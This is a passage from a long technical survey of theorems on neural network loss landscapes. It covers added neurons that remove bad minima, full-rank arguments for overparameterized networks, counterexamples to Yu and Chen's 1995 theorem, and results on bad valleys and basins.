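Multiplying the first equation by a and subtracting the second gives λa² = 0, so a = 0. This works because the exponential function is its own derivative. The penalty is necessary, since an earlier paper by some of the same researchers showed that bad minima can remain if the exponential neuron has no penalty.

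In the second part, the unused neuron tests the rest of the network. Since a = 0, small changes to w do not change the loss, and the points they lead to are also local minima. S must therefore be zero for every w close to the original one. Differentiating S repeatedly with respect to w gives

Σ sᵢ·exp(w·xᵢ + b)·P(xᵢ) = 0

for every polynomial P. Choose a P that is at least 1 on examples with label 1 and at most −1 on examples with label −1. The slope sᵢ is never positive for label 1 and never negative for label −1, so no term in the sum is positive. They can add up to zero only if every sᵢ is zero, which means that each example's loss is at its lowest value.

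Liang and colleagues also proved a version with one exponential neuron in each layer, which requires a differentiable activation function, and another with a neuron that raises its input to a fixed power. If the loss is convex, the same input can appear in the examples with two different labels. They concluded that adding just one neuron to any network gives it a good landscape.

*Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extended the theorem to networks with several outputs by adding one exponential neuron per output. The extended theorem holds for any convex differentiable loss, including squared loss and cross-entropy, and does not require the network to fit the data.

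### Paths that descend forever

The proof never changes the original weights. It uses no property of the original network, although training that network is supposed to be the hard part. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Kenji Kawaguchi showed in 2019 that the same trick works for any differentiable function L(θ) whose lowest value is zero, whether or not it comes from a neural network. They replace L(θ) with

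L(θ)·(1 + a·exp(b))² + λa².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero forces a = 0 and then L(θ) = 0, so every critical point is a global minimum. But the construction moves the bad minima to infinity, so it does not make an arbitrary function easy to minimise.

Kawaguchi and Kaelbling give an example with one training point, desired output 1, and a network stuck at output 2. The original loss is 1, and the modified loss is (1 + a·exp(w·x + b))² + λa². Choosing a = −exp(−w·x − b) makes the first term zero and leaves λa², which shrinks towards zero as b grows. With λ = 1 and w·x + b = 5, the modified loss is below 0.00005. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the modified loss by increasing b while the original network still outputs 2.

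Kawaguchi and Kaelbling prove that this holds in general. If the original weights are fixed at a point that is not a global minimum, no setting of the added weights gives a local minimum. They also construct a case where the gradient with respect to the original weights is zero for every setting of the added neuron, so gradient descent never changes those weights. Training that follows the gradient towards a local minimum of the modified loss either brings the original network to a global minimum or sends the added weights to infinity. This failure also applies to Liang and colleagues' theorem.

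The theorem can also be vacuously true. Its proof shows that at any local minimum of the modified loss, the original network fits the training data as well as any function could. If the network is too small to do that, the modified loss has no local minima for the theorem to apply to.

The modification may still help in practice. It is hard to tell whether a network is stuck at a bad minimum or a good one, but growing weights are easy to detect. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling suggest monitoring the weights and switching to a global search method when they grow too large. They also give examples in which the added neuron creates a descending path that the original loss did not have.

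Sun and colleagues point out that the problem also arises with unmodified losses. The loss (uvw − 1)² of a three-weight linear network has no bad local minima. But it falls from 4 towards 1 along the points u = −1/m, v = √m, w = 1/m, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, while v grows without limit. Kawaguchi's theorem on linear networks does not rule out such a path either.

Liang, Sun and Srikant answered the objection in a second paper in 2019, which Sun and colleagues summarise. They use the squared ReLU, max(0, z)², as the activation function, and a penalty that grows to infinity whenever any weight does, which rules out endless descent. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty on a neuron with input weights w, offset b and output weight a is

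(λⱼ/3)·(|a|³ + 2(‖w‖² + b²)^(3/2)).

Multiplying all three by α multiplies both the penalty and the neuron's output by α³, so they scale at the same rate, as Haeffele and Vidal's theorem requires. If the network has at least one more neuron than there are examples, and the coefficients λⱼ are small enough and avoid a set of exceptional values, every local minimum is global and classifies all training examples correctly. This result rules out both bad minima and endless descent, but only for an unusual activation function and a network with more neurons than training examples.

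A gap remained between the networks these proofs cover and ordinary ones. In 2023, *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training of a Shallow Neural Network in High Dimensions* still described bad local minima as a known feature of shallow networks, while noting that they tend to disappear, or that training avoids them, in certain limits, often with infinitely many neurons or examples.

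## Proofs for networks with more weights than training examples

The theorems about unused neurons need a special activation function, a penalty or a modified network. Other proofs cover networks closer to those people train, and assume more weights than training examples. A zero gradient then gives more equations than there are errors, and often the only solution is that every error is zero.

### The full-rank argument

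Take a network with one output, and let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be its error on example i. Let e be the vector of all n errors. Let G be the matrix with one row for each weight and one column for each example, where each entry is the derivative of the output on that example with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss is (2/n)Ge, so every critical point satisfies

Ge = 0.

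If G has rank n, its columns are linearly independent, so a combination of them is zero only if every coefficient is zero. Therefore e = 0, which means the network fits every example exactly and the critical point is a global minimum. G can have rank n only if the network has at least n weights.

For the first section's network with loss (vw − 1)², G is the single column (w, v). Its rank is 1 everywhere except at the origin, which is the only critical point with a loss above zero. In the version with a ReLU between the weights, G is zero wherever w is negative, and the bad minima lie there. In general, any critical point with a non-zero loss must lie where G has rank below n. A proof has to show that G has rank n everywhere, or that these critical points are not local minima. Sun and colleagues call this argument the foundation of the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes training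 in extremely wide networks.

The easiest way to reach rank n is to give the last hidden layer as many neurons as there are training examples. The rows of G that belong to the output weights contain the outputs of that layer, and n neurons can produce n independent rows. But for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, a network with one hidden layer would need 60,000 hidden neurons and about 47 million input weights.

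### Counting the weights of the hidden layer

Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, used the rows of G that belong to the hidden layer's input weights instead. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of k neurons, one output and no offsets, and it trains on squared loss. The activation function is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed nonzero slope s. They also multiply each neuron's output on each example by its own random number. This noise resembles ordinary dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training by multiplying their outputs by 0 or 1, but the theorem requires noise that comes from a continuous distribution and stays fixed.

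The theorem is that if n ≤ dk, then for any desired outputs and almost every choice of inputs and noise, every differentiable local minimum has zero loss. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, so inputs and noise drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and 60,000/784 is about 76.5, so 77 neurons are enough. Such a network has 60,445 weights, slightly more than the number of images.

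The proof has four steps.

1. Write aⱼ(x) for the factor by which neuron j multiplies its input on example x, which is the noise times 1 or s. The output is the sum over j of vⱼaⱼ(x)(wⱼ·x), where wⱼ and vⱼ are the neuron's input and output weights. Replace each product vⱼwⱼ with a single vector uⱼ. At a differentiable point, no factor aⱼ(x) changes under a small change of the weights, so the network is locally a linear regression on the dk products of a factor and an input coordinate.
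2. At a local minimum, the derivative with respect to each uⱼ is zero. This gives Ge = 0 for a matrix G whose column for example x lists those dk products. (If some vⱼ is zero, the ordinary gradient does not give the equation for that neuron. But if the equation fails, changing vⱼ and wⱼ together lowers the loss.)
3. Fix which neurons receive positive inputs on which examples. The columns of G are then dependent only where a certain polynomial in the inputs and the noise is zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume, so one choice with independent columns is enough. If n ≤ dk, one can give each example a different pair of a neuron and an input coordinate and set all its other products to zero.
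4. Changing the weights changes the signs of the neurons' inputs, but there are at most 2 to the power nk patterns of signs. Together, the exceptional sets of all patterns still have zero volume, so G has rank n at every setting of the weights at once.

The third step needs the noise, and the theorem is false without it. MNIST pixel values are never negative, so a leaky ReLU network can have weights that give every neuron a positive input on every image. The network is linear near such weights, and G has rank at most 784. With two or more hidden neurons, some of these weights compute the best linear fit to the data and are a differentiable local minimum with a loss above zero. The noise removes this minimum because it gives each image 77 random numbers of its own, which the network can use to fit the label. Soudry and Carmon call the role of dropout in their results purely theoretical and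 do not expect it to reduce training error on real data.

The theorem also holds for arbitrarily weak noise. If the noise changes each factor by one part in a million, the old minimum is no longer a critical point, but the slope there is only about a millionth of its usual size, so gradient descent could still spend a very long time near it.

Soudry and Carmon tested plain ReLU networks without dropout, with one or two hidden layers as wide as the input. The data were random points with random labels, or MNIST digits sorted into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. With one hidden layer, the classification error fell to zero once the number of hidden-layer weights exceeded the number of examples. Networks with two hidden layers followed this pattern less closely. G always had full rank in the larger networks, but sometimes did not in networks narrower than about 20 neurons.

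### Deeper networks and networks without noise

For deeper networks, Soudry and Carmon prove much less. Suppose the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers is at least n. Fix the weights of all earlier layers at almost any values, and treat the loss as a function of the last two weight matrices only. Every differentiable local minimum of this restricted loss is then zero. They note that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 17 million weights between its last two hidden layers and trained on 1.2 million images. (It has many outputs, though, and the theorem allows only one.)

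The restriction matters because training normally changes all the layers, and the early ones may end up at exceptional values. For example, with three or more weight matrices, G is zero when all the weights are zero. Soudry and Carmon describe bad minima in deep networks as fragile, in the sense that after a tiny random change to all the weights, freezing the early layers leaves a problem without bad differentiable minima. This does not rule out a bad minimum in the original loss.

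Later work removed the noise, but its result does not cover every region of weight space. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, divide the weight space of a plain ReLU network into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Suppose that dk is at least n and that k is at least a constant times log(n/(εd)). Then, for almost every data set, in all but a fraction ε of the regions, every differentiable critical point with non-zero output weights is a global minimum. The proof uses the fact that a random square matrix of zeros and ones is very unlikely to have dependent rows.

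This theorem's weakness is that it counts patterns that no weights can produce. If the input has at least n dimensions, every pattern can occur. But with 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, a single neuron can produce only about 2^6,000 of the 2^60,000 conceivable patterns. The fraction of patterns that the theorem excludes could then contain every pattern that can occur.

Karhadkar and colleagues therefore also measure regions by volume. If the weights are random and the examples are not too similar, G has rank n with high probability at a width that grows in proportion to n/d. In their experiments, the width needed for full rank at random starting weights grew linearly with the number of examples, and more slowly when the inputs had more dimensions. These results cover only the weights where training starts. Training could still lead into a region where G has lower rank, such as the one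 where all neurons are active and the network is linear.

### Minima at the kinks

These theorems mostly cover differentiable minima. The loss of a ReLU or leaky ReLU network has a kink wherever some neuron's input on some example is exactly zero, and a local minimum can lie on one. Soudry and Carmon looked for such minima by training a network with 25 hidden neurons on 100 random examples and then slowly reducing the step size. Typically the neurons' inputs settled at clearly non-zero values while the loss fell to about 10⁻³¹, so the minimum was differentiable. But in some runs a few inputs shrank to about 10⁻¹⁶, which suggests that training can also converge to a kink.

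With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), every local minimum lies on a kink unless the loss is constant around it. Laurent and von Brecht (2017) proved this in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* for networks of any depth with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. They divide the weight space into cells in which no neuron and no hinge switches between its two linear pieces. Inside a cell, the output is a sum of products with at most one weight from each layer, so each weight enters the loss only to the first power. The second derivative with respect to any single weight is therefore zero, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian add up to zero. A function with this property throughout a cell has no local minimum inside it unless it is constant there.

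The hinge loss of a model with a single weight w can have its minimum at a kink. Suppose the examples are x = 1 with label 1 and x = 2 with label −1. The total loss is max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 2w). It falls with slope −1 until w = −½ and rises with slope 1 just after, so its minimum of 1.5 is at the kink.

Laurent and von Brecht call a local minimum flat if it lies in a cell of constant loss or on the edge of one, and sharp otherwise. They prove that the loss at a sharp minimum is always above zero. For fully connected leaky ReLU networks and almost all data, the loss at a flat minimum is zero. If such a network can fit the data, its flat minima are therefore global and its sharp minima are bad. A theorem about differentiable minima would not cover any of these bad minima.

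With plain ReLUs, flat minima can be bad too. Laurent and von Brecht study networks with one hidden layer on linearly separable data. With leaky ReLUs, they find no bad minima, differentiable or not. With plain ReLUs, bad minima exist, and at each of them some example activates no hidden neuron, so the hidden layer outputs zero for that example. These results are for two classes and do not carry over to the usual multiclass hinge loss.

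The squared loss, by contrast, can curve upwards inside a cell, so differentiable minima do occur. Karhadkar and colleagues also covered the kinks, but only for one-dimensional inputs. They proved that all local minima are global in all but a fraction ε of the regions that occur, provided the network has at least 2n·ln(n/ε) neurons for n training examples. With 100 examples and ε = 1%, that is 1,843 neurons.

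### One very wide layer

Smooth activation functions avoid the problem of kinks. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) covers fully connected networks of any depth with any number of outputs. The activation function must be strictly increasing and analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The sigmoid and softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, meet these conditions, but the ReLU itself does not. The training inputs must all be different. The analysis allows the squared loss and some non-convex losses.

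Their main theorem requires a hidden layer with at least n − 1 neurons. In such a network, a critical point is a global minimum if it meets two conditions. First, every weight matrix after the one directly following the wide layer must have rank equal to the number of neurons in its output, which is possible only if the layers do not get wider again on the way to the output. Second, the critical point must be non-degenerate, meaning that the Hessian for the weights of some of the later layers, including the one directly after the wide layer, has no zero eigenvalue.

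Nguyen and Hein's proof runs as follows.

1. Write F for the matrix that holds the wide layer's outputs, with one row for each example, and add a column of ones for the offsets of the next layer. If this extended matrix has rank n, a zero gradient implies that the loss has zero slope with respect to every neuron input in the next layer, on every example. This is the full-rank argument applied to a hidden layer.
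2. The slopes of neighbouring layers are related through a weight matrix of full rank and the positive slope of the activation function. If they are zero in one layer, they are therefore zero in the next. Repeating this up to the output shows that the loss on every example is at its lowest value.
3. The extended matrix has rank n for almost all weights. Its determinants are analytic functions of the weights, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. To find one setting with rank n, Nguyen and Hein line the examples up along some direction and give the neurons steep activation curves that switch on at successive examples.
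4. A critical point may still lie in the exceptional set. Non-degeneracy then implies that for every small change to the early layers, a small change to the later layers keeps their gradient at zero. Some of these nearby points have rank n and are global minima by the first two steps. Since they lie as close to the critical point as one likes, the loss there must also be the global minimum.

The non-degeneracy condition can hold only if the wide layer has exactly n − 1 neurons. With n or more neurons, the extended matrix has at least n + 1 columns of length n, so the columns are linearly dependent. Changing the next layer's weights along this dependence leaves every output on the training set unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every point. With n − 1 neurons, the condition already forces the extended matrix to have rank n. The first two steps are therefore the useful part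 of the theorem, since they hold at any width of at least n − 1, for every critical point where the ranks are full.

Nguyen and Hein's proof does not establish their conclusion that almost all local minima are global. The weights it excludes have zero volume, but the critical points usually have zero volume too. All the critical points with a high loss could therefore be among the excluded weights, as the origin is for the loss (vw − 1)².

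They acknowledge that the theorem does not exclude bad minima that are degenerate or have low-rank weight matrices. They conjecture that low-rank bad minima do not exist, because every neighbourhood of such a point contains full-rank matrices, which give the network more freedom to lower the loss. They also expect networks with somewhat fewer than n neurons in their widest layer to behave well, and mention one with 10,000 hidden neurons and 50,000 training examples. In support, they prove a result for a squared version of the hinge loss that has no width condition. If a critical point has full-rank weight matrices after some layer, and linear functions of that layer's outputs can separate the classes, the point is a global minimum.

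### Convolutional networks

A width of n is easier to reach in a convolutional network, where each filter (a small set of weights) produces one neuron for every patch of the image. In *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, Nguyen and Hein (2018) compared the widest layers of well-known image classifiers with the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. The first layer of VGG has at least 3 million neurons and the widest layer of Inception v3 has 1.3 million, but ResNet's widest layer has only about 800,000.

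They prove that with analytic activation functions and almost all weights, a layer with at least n neurons gives linearly independent outputs on the n examples. The theorem about the loss also requires that the layer after the wide one be fully connected, that later layers not get wider, and that the network not use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each patch. Under these conditions, the squared loss is zero at every critical point where the wide layer's outputs are linearly independent and the later weight matrices have full rank. This version drops the non-degeneracy condition.

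VGG meets the width condition but not the others, because its wide first layer does not feed a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, a zero gradient means only that the derivatives sum to zero over all the places that share a weight, so the individual derivatives may be nonzero. Nguyen and Hein leave this case open.

They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST with between 10 and 100 filters in its first layer. The theory requires at least 89 filters, which give 60,164 neurons. With 30 filters, or 20,280 neurons, the network already classified every training image correctly, so the width condition is far from necessary for fitting the training set. At 89 filters the layer's outputs were linearly independent, as predicted, but only barely, since the smallest singular value of their matrix was 2 × 10⁻⁸.

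Nguyen and Hein conjecture that critical points the theorem doesn't cover are not bad local minima either. They argue that every neighbourhood of such a point contains points with independent outputs, from which a descending path leads to zero loss. They say this contradicts the definition of a local minimum, but the same inference had already failed in the 1990s.

### An error from the 1990s

Karhadkar and colleagues trace the idea that extra weights improve the landscape back at least to work by Poston and co-authors in 1991. In 1995 Yu and Chen published a theorem that many later writers relied on. According to the theorem, every local minimum is global for a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, squared loss and at least as many hidden neurons as examples, if some input coordinate has a different value in every example.

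Yu and Chen showed that from any point, an arbitrarily small change of the weights can reach a point from which a path of strictly decreasing loss leads to a global minimum. They concluded that there are no bad local minima. Sun and colleagues explain that this does not follow, because the small change may raise the loss slightly, and the path may have to go a long way before the loss falls below its original value.

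Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a one-neuron network trained on a single example with input 1 and desired output 1. The activation function is φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, so the loss is

(1 + v(w − 1)²/8)².

At v = w = 1 the output is 0 and the loss is 1. For all nearby weights, v is still positive, so the output is at most 0 and the loss is at least 1. The point is therefore a local minimum, and a bad one, because v = −8 and w = 2 give zero loss. Changing w to 1.1 raises the loss to 1.0025, but if v then decreases to −800, the loss falls the whole way to zero. It drops below 1 only once v is negative, far from the starting point.

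The property Yu and Chen proved rules out strict bad minima. A strict minimum is surrounded by a rim of higher loss, which a descending path cannot cross if it starts close enough to the minimum. Flat minima have no such rim, so this argument does not apply to them.

Ding and colleagues found counterexamples, which show that the theorem is false and not only that its proof has a gap. They had conjectured that wide networks have no bad minima for a large class of activation functions, and they proved this for one and two training examples. The proof failed for three, which led them to construct the counterexamples.

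Three training examples are enough to show the idea. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the desired outputs are 0, 3 and 0, and the network has one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, of any width. If every neuron has input weight 0 and offset −1, and the output weights are positive and add up to 1 + e, about 3.72, the network outputs 1 for every input and its squared errors add up to 6.

This is a local minimum. A small change to the weights can shift the output up or down, tilt it, or bend it. The output 1 is already the best straight-line fit to the data, so shifting and tilting do not help. The sigmoid curves upwards at −1 and the output weights are positive, so every small bend is upwards, while a better fit requires a downward bend. With three or more neurons the network can fit the data exactly, so the minimum is bad. Yu and Chen's network has no offsets, but a second input coordinate fixed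 at 1 serves the same purpose. The construction is impossible with only two examples, because a straight line fits them exactly.

The general theorem of Ding and colleagues covers networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation function must have a point where its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero. If the number of examples n is larger than d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the input dimension, then for almost all inputs some choice of desired outputs creates a bad local minimum. For inputs the size of MNIST images, n must exceed 308,504, so the theorem does not apply to MNIST itself.

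The desired outputs must also fit the inputs exactly, which randomly chosen outputs would almost never do. Ding and colleagues removed this limitation for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, one input and at least as many neurons as examples. With six or more examples, the bad minimum exists for a set of desired outputs with positive volume. Activation functions that are linear on some stretch, such as the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, need no special outputs. If every hidden layer is wider than the input and n is above d + 1, almost all data sets give a local minimum with a loss above zero. This minimum is bad whenever the network can fit the data exactly.

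These counterexamples contradict some of the earlier statements and leave others untouched.

| Earlier statement | Contradicted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Chen's theorem on wide sigmoid networks | Yes | The three-example network meets its conditions |
| The conjecture in Nguyen and Hein's paper on convolutional networks | Yes | It covers fully connected networks, and the construction also works with two classes and one output for each |
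| The theorem in Nguyen and Hein's earlier paper | No | In the three-example network, every neuron gives the same output on all examples, so the ranks are not full |
| Their conjecture about low-rank matrices, for linearly independent inputs | No | The counterexamples need more than d + 1 examples |
| Soudry and Carmon's theorem for one hidden layer | No | The counterexamples have no noise |
| Karhadkar and colleagues' theorems | No | They allow bad minima in a small share of regions |
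| The theorems on squared neurons | No | They fix the output weights and use no offsets |
| Liang and colleagues' added exponential neuron | No | It changes the network and the loss |

The three-example minimum is flat, and a search can leave it without increasing the loss. If one neuron's output weight becomes −1 and another's grows to compensate, the output and the loss stay the same. The neuron with the negative weight can then bend the output downwards, which lowers the loss. The theorems on bad valleys and basins concern escapes of this kind.

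## Proofs that rule out bad valleys and basins

Flat bad minima like the one in the three-example network exist at any width, so several theorems establish something weaker. They show that every starting point has a path to the lowest loss along which the loss never increases, or at least that no bad minimum lies in a region surrounded by higher loss.

These claims are about sublevel sets. The sublevel set at level c contains all weight settings whose loss is at most c. It may consist of several disconnected pieces, like separate lakes in a landscape flooded to height c. A bad valley is a piece, at some level, that contains no global minimum. A bad basin is a closed and bounded set of weight settings that contains no global minimum and has a lower loss than all the points just outside it.

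Two curves show how a bad local minimum differs from a bad valley or a bad basin. The first falls to a flat shelf at height 1, falls again to its lowest point at height 0, and then rises. The points inside the shelf are bad local minima, but water that covers the shelf also covers the lowest point, in the same lake, so there is no bad valley. The second curve is the same except for a bump of height 2 between the shelf and the final drop. Water at height 1.5 forms two lakes on this curve. The lake over the shelf is a bad valley, and the shelf is a bad basin.

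The third curve comes from Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*:

f(t) = min(1 + eᵗ, (1 − t)²).

The loss has its lowest value, 0, at t = 1. To the left of that point it rises to a peak of about 1.73 and then falls towards 1 without ever reaching it. The points left of the peak where the loss is at most 1.5 form a separate region that extends left forever, which is a bad valley. There is no bad basin, because the loss has no lowest point in that region, and there is no bad local minimum either. A search that starts at t = −1 moves left forever, and its loss stays above 1.

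A landscape without bad valleys has no bad basins, because water that covers a bad basin without spilling over its rim forms a lake with no global minimum, which is a bad valley. The reverse is false, since the third curve has a bad valley but no bad basin.

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) note in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* that a loss has no bad valleys exactly when every point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. Cross-entropy often has no global minimum, because it may approach zero only as the weights grow to infinity. Theorems about cross-entropy therefore require only that the loss along the path come arbitrarily close to zero.

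### Connected sublevel sets

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, studied a stronger property, that every sublevel set is a single connected piece. This rules out bad valleys, because the one piece contains the global minimum. It also excludes some harmless landscapes, such as the loss (1 − w²)², which has global minima at 1 and −1. Its sublevel set at level ½ has two pieces, but each contains a global minimum, so neither is a bad valley.

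"Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization" proves that a linear network with squared loss has connected sublevel sets if every hidden layer is wider than the narrower of the input and output layers. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output shows why equal width is not enough. Its loss (vw − 1)² is below 1 only where the weights v and w have the same sign, so the weights with loss below 1 form two separate pieces. With two hidden neurons, v and w are vectors in the plane and the loss is (v·w − 1)². Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, and a half turn takes (v, w) to (−v, −w), so the pieces are connected.

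With weight decay, their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. The result cannot extend to deeper networks, because weight decay can give them a strict bad minimum at the origin, as it does in the three-weight network. Venturi and colleagues later proved that linear networks with squared loss and no weight decay have no bad valleys, whatever their depth, widths and data.

ReLU networks generally have disconnected sublevel sets. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, but there may be no low-loss path between the two settings. In Freeman and Bruna's example, with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the loss is close to zero at both settings, but every path between them passes through a point where it is at least ½. This does not show that the network has a bad valley, since both settings are equally good.

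Their main theorem therefore allows the loss to rise slightly along a path. It concerns the population loss of a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons, d inputs and one output, with a penalty on the output weights. Any two parameter settings with loss at most λ are connected by a four-part path along which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a bound ε.

1. Change only the output weights until they are the best ones for the current hidden neurons. The loss is convex in these weights, so it does not rise.
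2. Merge neurons whose input weights point in nearly the same direction, which frees some neurons. Only this part can climb above both of its ends, and the climb is proportional to the angle between the merged neurons.
3. Give the freed neurons the input weights of the best small network, and then shift the output weights onto them.
4. Follow the same steps backwards to reach the second setting.

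In a wide layer many neurons must point in similar directions, so the climb shrinks as the layer grows. Freeman and Bruna bound it by a term of order k^(−1/d), where k is the number of neurons and d is the input dimension. For images with 784 pixels, halving this bound takes 2^784 times as many neurons, a number with 237 digits. The theorem shows that the climb vanishes as the width goes to infinity, but it gives no useful bound for networks of practical size.

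They also searched for paths between trained networks. Their algorithm trains two networks from different random starts to a chosen loss and checks the loss along the straight line between them. If the loss exceeds the chosen value anywhere on the line, the algorithm takes the network at the highest point, trains it down to the chosen loss, and repeats the check between that network and each of the original two. It found a path in every case they tried except a small network they had designed to be disconnected. The successful cases included convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 and a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. The paths became longer and more curved as the chosen loss fell.

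If the algorithm finds a path between two networks, they are connected, but if it fails, they may still be connected. The experiments also measured the loss on test data, whereas theorems about the empirical loss concern the training data. A path between two networks that training has reached gives no information about valleys that training never enters.

### The intrinsic dimension

Venturi and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer, a continuous activation function and a convex loss has no bad valleys if the number of hidden neurons is at least the intrinsic dimension. Each hidden neuron computes a function φ(w·x) of the input x, where φ is the activation function and w is the neuron's weights, and the output is a weighted sum of these functions. The intrinsic dimension is the largest number of such functions, over all choices of w, that are linearly independent on the data.

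On a training set of n examples, the intrinsic dimension is at most n, because the loss depends only on a function's values at those examples. A width of n is therefore always enough to rule out bad valleys. The proof constructs a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never increases.

1. Suppose the neurons' functions do not yet span the whole space. Since there are at least as many neurons as dimensions, one neuron's function is a weighted sum of the others. Shift its output weight onto the others so that the network's output stays the same.
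2. This neuron now has no effect, so its input weights can change freely. Move them to a function that the other neurons cannot produce together.
3. Repeat until the neurons span the space. Then move the output weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in them, so it never rises.

The one-neuron ReLU network with loss (1 − v·max(0, w))² meets the condition because it has one neuron and one example. At the bad minimum v = w = −1, the neuron outputs zero, so changing v to 1 leaves the loss at 1. If w then increases from −1 to 1, the loss stays at 1 until w passes zero and then falls to 0. The landscape therefore has no bad valley, even though half the plane consists of bad local minima.

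Venturi and colleagues warn that this proof avoids the real difficulty, since with n neurons the output weights alone can fit the data. The population loss is harder to analyze. For inputs from a continuous distribution, the intrinsic dimension is finite only if the activation function is a polynomial. With squared neurons and d inputs, this dimension is d(d + 1)/2, or 5,050 for 100 inputs. For these networks with squared loss and one output, they reduce the required width to 2d + 1, or 201 for 100 inputs.

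They prove the opposite for non-negative activation functions that are not polynomials, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. For any such function and any network with at least two inputs, however many hidden neurons it has, some data distribution gives the squared loss a bad valley. The valley's floor can be arbitrarily high, and so can the climb needed to leave it. The valley also has positive volume, so a random start can land in it. This does not contradict the result for training sets, because such a distribution must contain more distinct inputs than the network has neurons.

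### Deep networks

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks*, ruled out bad valleys for deep networks with skip connections to the output layer. Their theorem covers cross-entropy, standard activation functions and convolutional layers, with almost no assumptions on the data. But the network needs as many neurons connected directly to the output as it has training examples, or 50,000 for CIFAR10. Once the outputs of these neurons are linearly independent, the direct connections can fit any labels on their own.

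Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, did not need skip connections. The basic theorem, as restated in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021), is that every sublevel set is connected if the training inputs are linearly independent and each layer of neurons is narrower than the one before. Linear independence is a severe restriction, since it allows at most 784 training images of 784 pixels. It is not needed when one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples and the inputs are all different. A path that leaves the network's output unchanged then leads to weights at which that layer's outputs are linearly independent, and these outputs can replace the inputs in the theorem. The loss therefore has no bad valleys for any training data with distinct inputs.

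The proof requires strictly monotonic activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Nguyen notes that the theorem rules out strict bad minima but not flat ones.

Li and colleagues proved only that there are no bad basins, but their theorem covers every continuous activation function. The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, the loss is convex in the output, and the training inputs are non-zero and all different.

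1. For some smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid, an arbitrarily small change to the weights makes the last hidden layer's outputs linearly independent. From there, changing the output weights lowers the loss all the way to its lowest value. This is the property that Yu and Chen had proved for one hidden layer, and it rules out bad basins just as it rules out strict bad minima.
2. Every continuous function is a limit of such smooth functions.
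3. The rim of a basin has a positive height. If a network with some continuous activation function had a bad basin, a network with a close enough smooth approximation would have one too, which the first step excludes.

The third step uses the fact that a basin is bounded, so it does not carry over to valleys.

No width below n rules out bad basins for all activation functions. Li and colleagues show that for almost any n one-dimensional inputs and any width below n, some activation function and desired outputs give a network with one hidden layer a bad basin. Even a network with n − 1 neurons can have a strict bad minimum. For a particular activation function, bad basins may disappear at a smaller width. If the function is piecewise linear, with value and slope zero at zero, that width lies between (n − 1)/2 and n.

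ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no bad basins at any width. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive α and dividing its output weight by α does not change the output, so every point lies on a path to infinity along which the loss is constant. No bounded set can therefore be surrounded by higher loss. But Venturi and colleagues showed that these networks can still have bad valleys, so the absence of bad basins is little reassurance.

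### A narrow network inside a wide one

Adding neurons to a narrow network can turn a bad minimum into a region from which the loss can be reduced further. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described how this happens. In a network with one hidden layer at a critical point, a neuron with input weights w and output weight v can be replaced by two neurons, each with input weights w, and with output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. The wider network computes the same function and is also at a critical point for every value of λ, so the original critical point becomes a line of critical points with equal loss, called a plateau.

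Whether these points are local minima depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Change the first copy's input weights by a small vector a and the second's by −λa/(1 − λ). The first-order effects on the output cancel. For the loss ½Σeₖ², where eₖ is the error on example k, the change is about

½ · λ/(1 − λ) · aᵀHa, with H = Σₖ eₖ·v·φ″(w·xₖ)·xₖxₖᵀ.

The factor λ/(1 − λ) is positive for λ between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. If the narrow network was at a local minimum with a loss above zero, the outcome depends on λ and on the eigenvalues of H.

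| Eigenvalues of H | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minimum | Saddle |
| All negative | Saddle | Local minimum |
| Some positive, some negative | Saddle | Saddle |

In the three-example network, H has one positive eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue. Giving one neuron a negative output weight therefore creates a saddle, a way out of the network's flat minimum.

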